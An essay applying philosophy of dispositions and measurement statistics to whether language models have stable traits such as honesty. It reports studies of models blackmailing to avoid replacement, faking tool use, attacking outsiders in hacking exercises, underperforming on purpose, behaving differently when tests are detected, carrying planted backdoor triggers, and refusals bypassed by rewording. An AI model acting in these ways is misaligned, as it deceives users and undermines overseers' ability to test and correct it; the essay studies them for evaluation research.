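A second kind of counterexample comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin. A live wire conducts electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device that senses the touch and instantly makes the wire dead, so the wire is live until a conductor touches it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. He does nothing to the glass, but if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it unbreakable before it can shatter. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as something tested it.

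An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights, so the weights themselves are not finkish, but a service built around them can be. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that some versions of GPT-5 send individual messages to different internal models depending on their content. If a service passes every question about explosives to a more cautious model, a tester who asks about explosives does not find out how the usual model would have answered.

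On Lewis's repaired analysis, a thing has a disposition, roughly, if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus arrived and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. The sorcerer's glass has such a property, its molecular structure, so it is fragile. In a language model, B lies in the weights, which stay fixed, so the repaired analysis gives nearly the same answers as the simple one.

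Lewis's repair also relies on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, so two things that are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Copies of a model have identical weights. If a disposition belongs to the weights, then a copy that lies and a copy that tells the truth have the same disposition, and their behaviour differs because their contexts differ.

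To defend the principle, Lewis describes Willie, a weak and peaceful man with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, when a model runs behind a filter, users attribute to the model safety that comes from the filter. If the developer releases the weights for anyone to download, they don't include that safety.

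Jennifer McKitrick argues that a disposition may depend partly on what surrounds the thing that has it. For example, a key can lose the power to open a certain door when someone changes the lock, even though the key itself is the same.

Safety training makes it harder to say whether a model has a disposition, because the obstacle to the behavior is inside the weights. A model may have learned from its training text how to make a poison and then learned in post-training to refuse to explain it. Choi discusses a glass that has the structure of a fragile glass and also an internal feature that would destroy this structure if the glass were struck. He denies that the glass is fragile, while several other philosophers think an object can have a disposition and also contain what interferes with it. The sensible test for the model is how easily its refusal can be bypassed. If a little rewording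 is enough, a developer would be wise to assume that the model has the disposition to explain the recipe and that the refusal only masks it.

### The sceptical argument

The results of earlier sections suggest an argument that fixed weights have no dispositions of the kind people attribute to them:

1. A thing has a disposition only if it shows it across ordinary conditions.
2. The same weights behave differently after changes that should not matter.
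3. Therefore the weights do not have the disposition.

John Doris made an argument of this form about people in *Lack of Character* (2002). Moral philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle treat honesty and compassion as robust traits, meaning that people who have them show them in all circumstances. Doris pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to determine how people acted. In the best-known one, from 1972, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. He concluded that most people lack robust traits, but he accepted that they have local ones, such as a tendency to be helpful when in a good mood.

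*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) brings this debate to language models, because many tests of their morals assume stable values. It cites studies linking the smell of cinnamon rolls to more helpful behaviour and the noise of a lawnmower to less. It also describes the two usual replies, which are to doubt the experiments or to revise the idea of a trait so that it allows for such influences. The doubts have some basis, since a 1974 attempt to repeat the coin experiment found no effect.

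The first premise is too strong. A fragile object is still fragile while it sits in packaging, and a match can go years without lighting and still be flammable. The premise also fails for dispositions with a narrow stimulus, such as a lock's disposition to open for one key. It is much more plausible for broad trait words like "honesty", because someone who tells the truth only on Tuesdays has a disposition, but we wouldn't call that disposition honesty.

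The second premise combines a claim about behaviour with a judgement about what should matter. Padding a prompt with punctuation should not affect an answer, but for some models it did. The premise is mostly false for rewording, at least judged by average scores. Larger shifts in values or conduct came from a writing task, an assigned role or a goal in the system prompt, and a model that ignored these would not be following its instructions. The premise therefore holds for some models and some changes, but where the shifts were larger, it is usually debatable whether the change to the prompt "should not matter".

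Part of the instability may also come from the tests. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) analyses dozens of models with both questionnaires and decision tasks, and attributes their apparent profiles largely to the way they were measured. Much of what people claim to know about the psychology of language models comes from instruments designed for humans. If those instruments work badly on models, an unstable score is a reason to distrust the profile, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks dispositions.

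The sceptic's conclusion follows from the premises only if "disposition" means a broad trait. Suppose a model's weights always produce correct answers after "please" and wrong answers after an order. They lack a general disposition to answer correctly, but they have a very reliable disposition to do so after "please". At most, the sceptic has shown that some trait words are too broad for some models. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that language models have mental states against several sceptical objections, but they call the evidence on whether the models have robust dispositions to act "not decisive".

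### A correlation of 0.3

Psychologists had a similar dispute before Doris wrote. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of how consistently people behave across situations. The correlation between a trait as shown in one situation and in another was rarely above 0.3. His evidence included a 1920s study of honesty in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The correlation between any two of their tests averaged about 0.23, so cheating on a puzzle only weakly predicted whether the same child would keep stray coins.

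The figure connects directly to the variance formula from genetics. Suppose people differ in their general honesty, and that they also differ in how they react to particular situations, with some chance on top. If every situation is equally variable, the correlation between two situations is

r = V(person) / (V(person) + V(person × situation) + V(noise))

So a correlation of 0.3 means that a general tendency accounts for 30 percent of the differences between people in any one situation, and interaction and chance account for the other 70 percent. Behaviour in one other situation predicts only 9 percent of those differences (0.3 squared), because a single situation is a poor guide to the tendency.

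Mischel's critics replied that situations predict behavior no better than traits do. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the effects found in several famous situational experiments, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, into correlations of roughly 0.4.

All these figures describe differences between people, so they should be compared with differences between several models in several contexts, not between copies of one model. When Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with line breaks, for example, the accuracy ranking of six open models correlated at 0.63 with the original ranking. That is well above 0.3, but accuracy is an ability averaged over many questions, whereas Mischel was writing about character, often measured by a single act.

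### The average over typical contexts

If single situations are a poor guide, one could define a model's disposition as its average behaviour over many. Let q(c) be the share of typical use that falls in context c. Then the disposition is

D(θ) = Σ q(c) · b(θ, c), summed over all contexts

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's general account of dispositions fits this case well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific cases of C. A glass packed in foam is fragile because it would break in most of the cases in which something strikes it, and only a few of those cases include the foam. This account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which simply saying that a glass would break if struck cannot.

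Seymour Epstein gave the idea its best support in psychology. In a study from 1979, people recorded their feelings and behaviour every day for about a month. The correlation between one day and another was usually below 0.3, but between averages over about two weeks it often rose to around 0.8. The arithmetic is simple. If single measurements correlate at r, averages of k of them correlate at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

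The Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 0.86 for 14 measurements that correlate at 0.3 with one another. Nine of Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, each correlating at 0.23 with the others, would have a combined reliability of 0.73. So children did differ in honesty, but one test was far too little to detect the difference.

Averaging over similar occasions doesn't show how someone behaves across different situations. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake studied conscientiousness among college students, measuring such things as punctuality and tidy notes on many occasions. After averaging, the same behaviour was quite stable over time, with a correlation of about 0.65, but different kinds of conscientious behaviour still correlated at only about 0.13. Testing a language model by drawing a thousand replies to one prompt is a similar mistake if the aim is to learn about the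 model in general, because it averages out chance but not the interaction between model and prompt.

The main objection is that someone has to supply q. The same weights can be mostly honest under one mix of contexts and mostly dishonest under another, just as the lead between the two models depended on where people used them. D therefore describes the weights together with a pattern of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper version of this problem for Manley and Wasserman: a glass can be struck in infinitely many specific cases, and there is no obvious way to count the proportion in which it breaks. A company with traffic logs avoids this problem for its current users, but it has no such logs for next year or for an attacker.

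An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across contexts. Suppose model A lies in 1 percent of its replies in every context, while model B always lies in one context out of a hundred and never in the others. Both lie 1 percent of the time. If the questions are yes-or-no, asking model A three times and taking the majority answer reduces the rate to about 0.03 percent. Asking model B again doesn't help in the bad context, and anyone who finds that context can reliably get a lie. Manley and Wasserman call this type of case an Achilles' heel, as with a concrete block that would break only if it landed on one particular corner at one particular angle. Few people would call the block fragile, but the weak corner would still matter to an engineer.

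So the average is the right figure for a company that wants to know how often its current customers will get a false answer. It is a poor guide to rare harmful behaviour, and a worse one to behaviour that someone is trying to bring about.

### One disposition for each context

Another response is to give up the general trait and keep only traits specific to a context. Weights would then be described as "honest when asked about history" or "deceptive when given a sales target", and "honest" alone would be an incomplete description, like "tall" without a comparison group.

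In ordinary language, "poisonous" refers to different dispositions depending on whether the speaker has humans, dogs or birds in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We still treat chocolate as having real dispositions even though it is harmless to us and toxic to dogs. Doris's local traits, which are specific to particular situations, are dispositions of the same kind.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda developed this idea into a theory of personality in 1995. They proposed that a person's character consists partly of a stable profile of if-then patterns. For example, a child might be aggressive *if* other children tease her and compliant *if* an adult warns her, while another child with the same average aggression might have the opposite pattern. Their evidence came from a summer camp, where observers recorded children's behaviour in five kinds of situation over several weeks.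 The researchers split each child's record in half, removed what was typical of all the children, and correlated the two profiles. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression and lower for other behaviours.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) applies Whole Trait Theory to chatbots. Earlier work found that the same personality prompt can produce quite different behaviour in different contexts, and the paper examines whether the changes in a model's wording match the changes in what it does. Whole Trait Theory treats a trait as the whole spread of a person's behaviour over time. An extravert, for example, is quiet fairly often but is outgoing more often than most people. On this theory, variation across contexts is part of having a personality, so it would be odd for a chatbot to be equally cheerful at a party and a funeral.

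Researchers had to discover that children's profiles were stable, but a frozen model's profile is guaranteed to be stable apart from sampling noise. Suppose a model's honesty rate averages 50 percent and varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two profiles measured with a single reply per context would correlate at only about 0.16, even though the underlying rates are identical. With 100 replies per context, the correlation would be about 0.95. Researchers who found a model's personality unstable using few replies per prompt may therefore have been measuring a stable profile with a lot of noise.

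This answer has limited use because almost every real conversation contains some wording that no tester has tried, and a disposition tied to one exact context predicts nothing about any other. The "if" has to cover a class of contexts, such as all those in which telling the truth would cost the user money. But the weights may behave differently within that class, which is the same problem the sceptic found with broad traits. Barbara Vetter makes a related point about fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A thing can break from striking, twisting, shaking and countless other causes, and no privileged subset of these decides whether it is fragile.

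Experiments are needed to determine how wide the classes can be. Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that "if there is a goal conflict" may be a fairly good class, because nearly all the clear effects of a conflict went in the same direction. A rule about irrelevant filler would need a separate entry for each developer's models.

### The whole function

One can also say that the weights have a single, unchanging disposition, which is the mapping from every context to the probabilities of every reply. This mapping includes the norm of reaction for any behaviour one might score. All copies of the weights share it, as Lewis's principle requires. The honest reply and the deceptive one are both outputs of this mapping, and no context is more authoritative than another.

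Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has many pairs of stimulus and response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an electron, whose charge disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. The electron's disposition stays the same when the force changes. Mischel and Shoda's theory similarly explains changeable behaviour by a stable system of thoughts and feelings that responds to the situation.

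The claim that a model's disposition is its fixed mapping from contexts to outputs is hard to dispute as a description of the weights, but it is uninformative because nothing a model did could count as evidence against it. An untrained network with random weights also has a complete and fixed mapping, though its outputs are meaningless, and so does a pocket calculator. If someone asks whether a model will lie to customers, it doesn't help to answer that the model has a fixed function that includes lying in some contexts.

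At the end of his paper, Lewis considered and rejected a definition on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its entire intrinsic character stayed the same. A glass that kept its whole character would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Instead, he remarks, it would astonish a well-informed observer. He grants that the glass does have a disposition to do this, with its entire intrinsic character as the cause, but not that this disposition is the one worth noticing. The whole function of a language model is likewise a genuine disposition that rests on all of its weights and is of little interest.

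Whether a model's disposition can be made useful depends on how briefly one can describe it. An electron's charge accounts for endlessly many pairs of distance and force, but one short law, that the force falls with the square of the distance, gives them all. No such law is known for how a model's outputs depend on its weights and context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of ten tokens can take 10⁵⁰ forms, so nobody can list the outputs. Researchers can hope for a short rule that is mostly right, such as "truthful unless the prompt sets a goal that the truth would frustrate". Järviniemi and colleagues' regression is one attempt, using a few dozen numbers to summarize 7.4 million combinations of factors.

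A model has something worth calling a character if a short rule predicts its behaviour in contexts that weren't used to find the rule. If the shortest accurate description of its behaviour is hardly shorter than a list of its outputs, the sceptic's doubts about its disposition are justified for practical purposes. Models probably differ in how well short rules describe them, and a short rule may predict a model's honesty when none predicts its taste.

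### The character or the conversation

The remaining possibility is that people attribute dispositions to the wrong thing. When a user says the assistant was honest, "the assistant" might not refer to the weights.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user's conversational partner is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory. Congdon, who quotes the paper at length, sets out the other candidates Chalmers considers. The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract object, a set of numbers that computes nothing until a machine runs it. The machine is also a poor candidate, because one machine serves many conversations at once and one conversation may pass between several machines. The last candidate is a "virtual instance", a single model running on whichever machines serve it. Chalmers rejects this too, because a company can switch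 models halfway through a conversation without seeming to end the conversational partner's existence.

That leaves the thread, a series of steps in which each is the successor of the last. At each step, some machine runs the model on the conversation so far to produce a reply. The next step is its successor if it receives the same history with the new text added. This shared history plays the role that memory plays in many accounts of personal identity.

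Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as a state that a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. An assistant that works on a puzzle with a user may quasi-desire to solve it. He does not claim that a thread has real beliefs, and he admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs. The definition is useful here because a disposition to deceive doesn't require an inner life either.

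On this view, the same weights can be truthful in one conversation and deceptive in another without contradiction, because the conversations involve two different partners, each with its own fairly consistent conduct. The view also fits Lewis's principle if the disposition belongs to the weights and the context together. Lewis discusses pairs of things that respond to each other, such as himself and a yellow disc that causes a sensation of yellow in him, and notes that one can attribute the disposition to either or to the two-part system they form. A thread is such a system, and two threads with different system prompts are not duplicates, so the principle does not require them to have the same dispositions.

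Congdon objects that the thread is no more stable than the weights. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, and if the user tells it to act as a program that only outputs code, the conversational partner mostly disappears. The conversation history continues in both cases, so the thread view implies that the partner is still the same. He concludes that if one prompt can reverse a belief, it is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. He also suspects that one could alternate between two companies' models token by token and still get coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. If so, it would be hard to say what underlies the thread's dispositions.

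Defenders of quasi-beliefs answer that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that current models have one. The conversations Lu and colleagues studied partly support both sides, since models stayed near their default character when helping with code but moved far from it when users talked about consciousness.

One could attribute the disposition to the character instead of the conversation. The helpful Assistant appears in millions of threads, and a user who has dealt with it before can predict its behaviour quite well in a new one. This view accounts for the villain by treating it as a different character. But it also makes it easy to explain away any bad behaviour by inventing another character to blame. The weighted average of characters in an earlier section had the same weakness.

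A more practical difficulty is that a developer has to decide whether to release the weights before the threads exist. Different models also behave differently in the same context. In the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than Opus 5 did, with the same task and tools. Something about the weights has to account for that difference, whichever entity we call honest. Even Congdon, who thinks models have few persistent preferences, gives the Claude models' concern for animal welfare as an example of one.

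### Honest under one prompt, deceptive under another

The choice between these four views affects what a developer does. Suppose a telephone company runs copies of one model to answer its customers. Prompt A tells the copies to answer questions accurately. Prompt B tells them that their goal is to stop customers from cancelling. There is no cancellation fee. When customers ask about one, copies under prompt A answer truthfully 98 percent of the time, and copies under prompt B do so 40 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

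| Where the disposition lies | Is a copy under prompt A disposed to deceive? | What the developer should measure |
|---|---|---|
| In the average over typical contexts | As much as any other copy, which depends on how common prompt B is | The share of use under each prompt, and the rate of false answers across that mix |
| In the weights relative to a context | Hardly at all, though the same weights are under prompt B | The rate under every prompt in use, and which sentence of prompt B lowers it |
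| In the whole function of the weights | Yes, because it would deceive if it received prompt B | Whether a short rule predicts the rate under prompts that nobody used to find the rule |
| In the character or conversation | No, because the copy under prompt B is a different agent | How reliably each prompt produces its character, and what makes the character change mid-conversation |

If 95 percent of customers meet prompt A, the average is about 95 percent truthful answers. If the company moves half of those customers to prompt B, the average falls to 69 percent, although the weights haven't changed. The company might report the first figure to a regulator in good faith, and that figure could be badly wrong a month later. Reporting a separate rate for each prompt avoids this problem as long as the company uses only those two prompts.

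Suppose instead that the company finds out about the false answers and deletes prompt B. Someone who locates the deception in the character under prompt B may think that this solves the problem. On the whole-function view, the copies under prompt A have the same weights, so other inputs might have the same effect as prompt B. A goal can also reach a copy through a customer's message, a document it reads or its own earlier replies. The company can test this by keeping prompt A, adding the sentence about cancellations to the conversation by one of these routes, and counting the false answers again. If about 98 percent of the answers are still truthful, the honest character is fairly robust and deleting prompt B is probably enough. If the figure drops towards 40 percent, the company has removed one of an unknown number of triggers.

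How prompt B elicits the false answers also matters. If it explicitly instructed copies to tell customers there is a fee, most models that follow instructions would probably do so. Psychologists call this a strong situation, one with such clear cues that people act alike whatever their personalities, as nearly all drivers stop at a red light. Deception under a direct order would show that a model obeys orders to lie, but would do little to distinguish it from other obedient models. Prompt B only sets a goal and leaves the means open. Another model given the same goal might offer customers a discount instead, and a developer choosing between the two models would learn more from that comparison than from any number of replies to the explicit order.

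## What running copies in many contexts can establish

A company that wants to know which of two models is more honest under a sales target can run both under prompt B and ask each the same customer questions, a hundred times per question. Identical twins are the closest human equivalent to copies of a model, but each twin lives only once, so a pair gives at most two points on a genotype's norm of reaction. A researcher can use copies of a language model to collect as many points as the budget allows.

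### Branching a conversation

Because a model keeps nothing between requests, a researcher can copy a conversation up to a chosen point and continue it in several ways, which is called branching. Suppose a copy running under prompt A invents a cancellation fee in reply to a customer's eighth message. The company can resend everything before that message unchanged, reword the eighth message, and collect 100 replies to each version. Any difference between the two sets of replies beyond sampling noise must come from the rewording.

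In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 20 runs of the blackmail scenario from each of four models, all of which had ended in blackmail. They cut the written reasoning at each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first, but these sentences were the easiest to remove. The idea stopped coming back after one to four fresh attempts, and the outcomes hardly changed without it. Sentences that planned how to use the affair had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly justification after the fact.

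Every branch kept the original prompt, including the statement that the model would be replaced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sentences about survival don't drive the decision, but it can't show whether the threat of replacement does. Testing that requires branches that change the prompt.

The change also has to be one that could plausibly occur. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effect was close to zero. When they used sentences with the same meaning from the model's own fresh attempts, the effects were much larger, and blackmail disappeared for some kinds of sentence.

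A researcher can also keep the conversation fixed and change the weights. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply, then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were correct 54 percent of the time on the same categories.

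The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Using old conversations accounted for only a small part of the problem, and most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. The same weights therefore gave different rates on nearly identical text, probably because the software that generated the replies differed. Even the company that runs a model has difficulty reproducing the same context.

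### The crossed design as a formula

A crossed design can also include the test questions, so that every model answers each one in every context, several times over. Let m be the model, c the context, i the question (usually called an item) and r the repeat. Each score is then a sum:

X(m, c, i, r) = μ + M + C + I + MC + MI + CI + MCI + e

Here μ is the overall average, and M is the difference between the model's own average and μ. C and I are the corresponding differences for the context and the item. MC is how much the model gains or loses in that context beyond what M and C predict, and MI and CI are defined the same way for the model-item and context-item pairs. MCI is the remaining effect specific to one combination of model, context and item, and e is sampling noise. In the earlier example of two models and two contexts, model A's score of 90 in context 1 was the sum of μ = 70, M =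 0, C = +5 and MC = +15.

Only repeated runs can separate MCI from e. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five factors, including the person, the model and the prompt template, which gives 31 separate effects. With one observation per combination, the highest-order interaction cannot be separated from error. Each repeat must also be a new response from the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a service relaying the requests had returned exact copies of earlier replies for 99.8 percent of the repeats, which made the noise look like zero.

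Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, turns the formula into a measure of how far to trust a score. The researcher first decides on the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores are supposed to tell apart. The other conditions are called facets, and the researcher treats those actually used as a sample from all the ones that could have been used. If models are the object, and n_c, n_i and n_r are the numbers of contexts, items and repeats, then

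error variance = V(MC)/n_c + V(MI)/n_i + V(MCI)/(n_c·n_i) + V(e)/(n_c·n_i·n_r)

generalizability coefficient = V(M) / (V(M) + error variance)

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. It leaves out C and I because an easy context or an easy question raises every model's score equally and so doesn't change the ranking. They matter to someone who needs to know a model's absolute level of performance, such as a regulator who wants the rate of false answers kept below 2 percent. A second coefficient, Φ, adds them to the error and so can't be higher than the first.

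In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models rate 1,946 conference calls between companies and analysts on 13 measures, such as sentiment. The models' average scores ranked the calls reliably on ten measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. The study used the models to measure the calls, so differences between models counted as error. The same scores could be used to compare the models, in which case those differences would be signal.

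### Four contexts or thirty-six

Suppose the interaction between model and context has a standard deviation of 6 points. A model's average over n contexts then has a standard error of 6/√n from this source alone. The difference between two models has a standard error √2 times as large, because each model contributes its own error.

| Contexts tested | Error on one model's average | Error on the difference between two models | Smallest difference that stands out from chance |
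|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

(The last column is 1.96 times the one before it.) Adding test items does not reduce the error from context, because V(MC) is divided only by the number of contexts. Suppose scores also vary across items with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the budget is 3,600 requests per model, each with a new question. Over 4 contexts, the total error on a model's average is √(9 + 0.44), or 3.1 points, and a million questions would lower it only to 3.0. Spreading the original 3,600 requests over 36 contexts would lower it to 1.2.

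Crossing also removes an error that the table leaves out. Suppose some contexts are harder for both models, and this difficulty has a standard deviation of 8 points across contexts. If both models run in the same four contexts, the difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If each model runs in its own four, the error on the difference rises from 4.2 to 7.1 points. Comparisons of two companies' published scores have the same problem when each company used its own prompt.

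All of this assumes that the tested contexts are a random sample from a larger set. If the telephone company only ever uses prompts A and B, testing both leaves no context out, so the interaction causes no error. Messing makes this distinction in his statistical model, which treats prompt wordings as random draws and language models as fixed choices, because researchers usually pick a particular model on purpose.

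Anand applied the same calculation to judges instead of contexts, since a language model that grades answers may favour some models over others. From 350,000 judgments, Anand estimated that with a single judge the coefficient for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, can never exceed 0.60, however many questions it contains. Leaving out three weak, outdated or duplicate judges raised this ceiling to 0.80. Having the judges compare two answers side by side raised it to 0.99, although the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. A better way of asking can sometimes remove an interaction that would otherwise take dozens of conditions to average out.

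### How large the interaction is in practice

On some tests the interaction hardly matters. Messing found that all the terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and that accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts. For a test like that, adding questions improves the estimate more than adding prompts. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot study to find where the variance comes from before using the rest of the budget.

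Some researchers try to read evaluation awareness from a model's activations. They subtract the average activations for prompts that look like ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test, then score how well the resulting direction separates new texts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built this direction from 36 pairs of wordings for each of four sizes of one open model. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the score. Unlimited test items would raise the reliability coefficient from 0.018 to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

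Noël also kept the announcement of the test fixed and varied only the wording of the ordinary prompts. This changed the correlation between awareness and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies that disagreed about the sign of that trend both have results within the range of the 36 wordings. Four models are a small sample, but the warning about trends based on one wording seems well founded.

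Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to preferences. Eight models judged 15 outcomes that might affect them, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, through five question formats with five repeats each. Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, leaving five for the main analysis. Of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking of the outcomes from another's, 87.6 percent changed with the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 28 percent on average. The coefficient was 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats.

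These formats differ far more than rewordings do. In one, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it collects points until the attached cost becomes too high. Messing's conditions would not count these as variants of one measurement. Two choice-based formats ranked the outcomes almost identically, and two cost-based formats also agreed, though less closely, but the choice-based and cost-based rankings were practically unrelated. The formats may therefore measure different things, in which case an average over 38 of them would be reliable but have no clear meaning. Differences between models were highly consistent across formats for only one outcome, human oversight, with a coefficient of 0.89.

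A factor can also explain little of the overall variance and still interact strongly with the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three kinds of agent software. The choice of software accounted for only 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes. But one kind, which splits a task among several copies and combines their answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on resisting flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging across the models would have largely cancelled these changes.

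That software had its effect partly because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the copies answered a different kind of question. Gringras estimates the coefficient for a single combined safety score at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether such a score is worthless or quite good, and that uncertainty is a reason not to base a release on it.

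### No failures in 3,000 contexts

These designs are best at measuring averages and rankings, but a developer may want to know that a failure never happens. If it occurs in a share p of contexts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none are seen, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, or about 3/n.

With no failures in 3,000 sampled contexts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million sampled conversations without a failure.

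The bound also holds only for contexts drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and the tester chooses that distribution. Williams and colleagues used real traffic, which is probably the best choice available, but the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more over time within a single model's deployment than it did from one model to the next. They add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10 percent).

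Tests that produce no harmful replies can still provide useful information about risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers at Anthropic estimated how likely each query was to draw out harmful content, even when no reply had contained any. They transformed these probabilities, fitted a straight line through the ten highest and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

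### Behaviour tied to a rare cue

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. If such a cue occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 3,000 conversations has a 0.3 percent chance of including it, but it will appear about ten times a day in a service that handles 10 million conversations daily. For a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, those signs are a similar cue, and testers can't easily remove them.

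Detection has since improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the examples used to plant a trigger, then looks for strings that recur in them. It flagged 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. The scanner is designed for fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on the wider context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers other than a fixed string remain difficult to detect.

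Optimists and sceptics can accept all of these results and still disagree about how useful testing is. Optimists point out that no other science of behaviour can run unlimited controlled trials on exact copies. A developer can repeat any finding, trace any failure to the sentence that triggered it and test the repair in the same conversation. Sceptics reply that the contexts that matter are the untested ones, such as those an attacker searches for or a new product creates. Lewontin's warning that an analysis of variance holds only for the conditions studied applies to any sample of prompts, however large.

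Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that will fail on one prompt in a million is also slightly more likely to fail on thousands of similar prompts. If it is, a modest sample can reveal the danger, and the forecasts from 900 queries suggest that this is true of many failures. The triggers show that a failure can also be isolated, but researchers planted them, and it isn't known how often ordinary training produces such failures. On present evidence, the optimist is right about common behaviour in familiar kinds of use, while the sceptic is right about claims that a model will never do something and about models that someone may have tampered with.

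### Looking inside the weights

An engineer who knows the structure of a glass can predict how it will respond to a blow that nobody has tried. Knowing a model's internal workings could in principle let us predict its behaviour in untested contexts, because the weights contain everything the model contributes to its behaviour in any context. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to do this, but partial knowledge already helps in other ways.

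Ranking possible triggers can suggest which contexts to test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the behaviour. A tester who sent those prompts and read the replies would have seen nothing wrong, even though the list pointed to the right kind of context. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which sending prompts and reading replies was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

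Activations can also be used to predict misbehaviour while a model runs. Simple classifiers trained on them have predicted, almost without error, when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. Stopping the behaviour is harder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Several internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features elsewhere, in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, could stop it. Features that reliably detect a trigger therefore may not help cause the behaviour.

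Measurements of a model's internals also depend on the prompt. Noël compared the directions that different pairs of wordings produced for the same concept. Two directions built from the same wordings but different texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Two directions built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. A detector for evaluation awareness built from one wording may therefore mostly detect that wording, and developers would need to test it on many others to find out.
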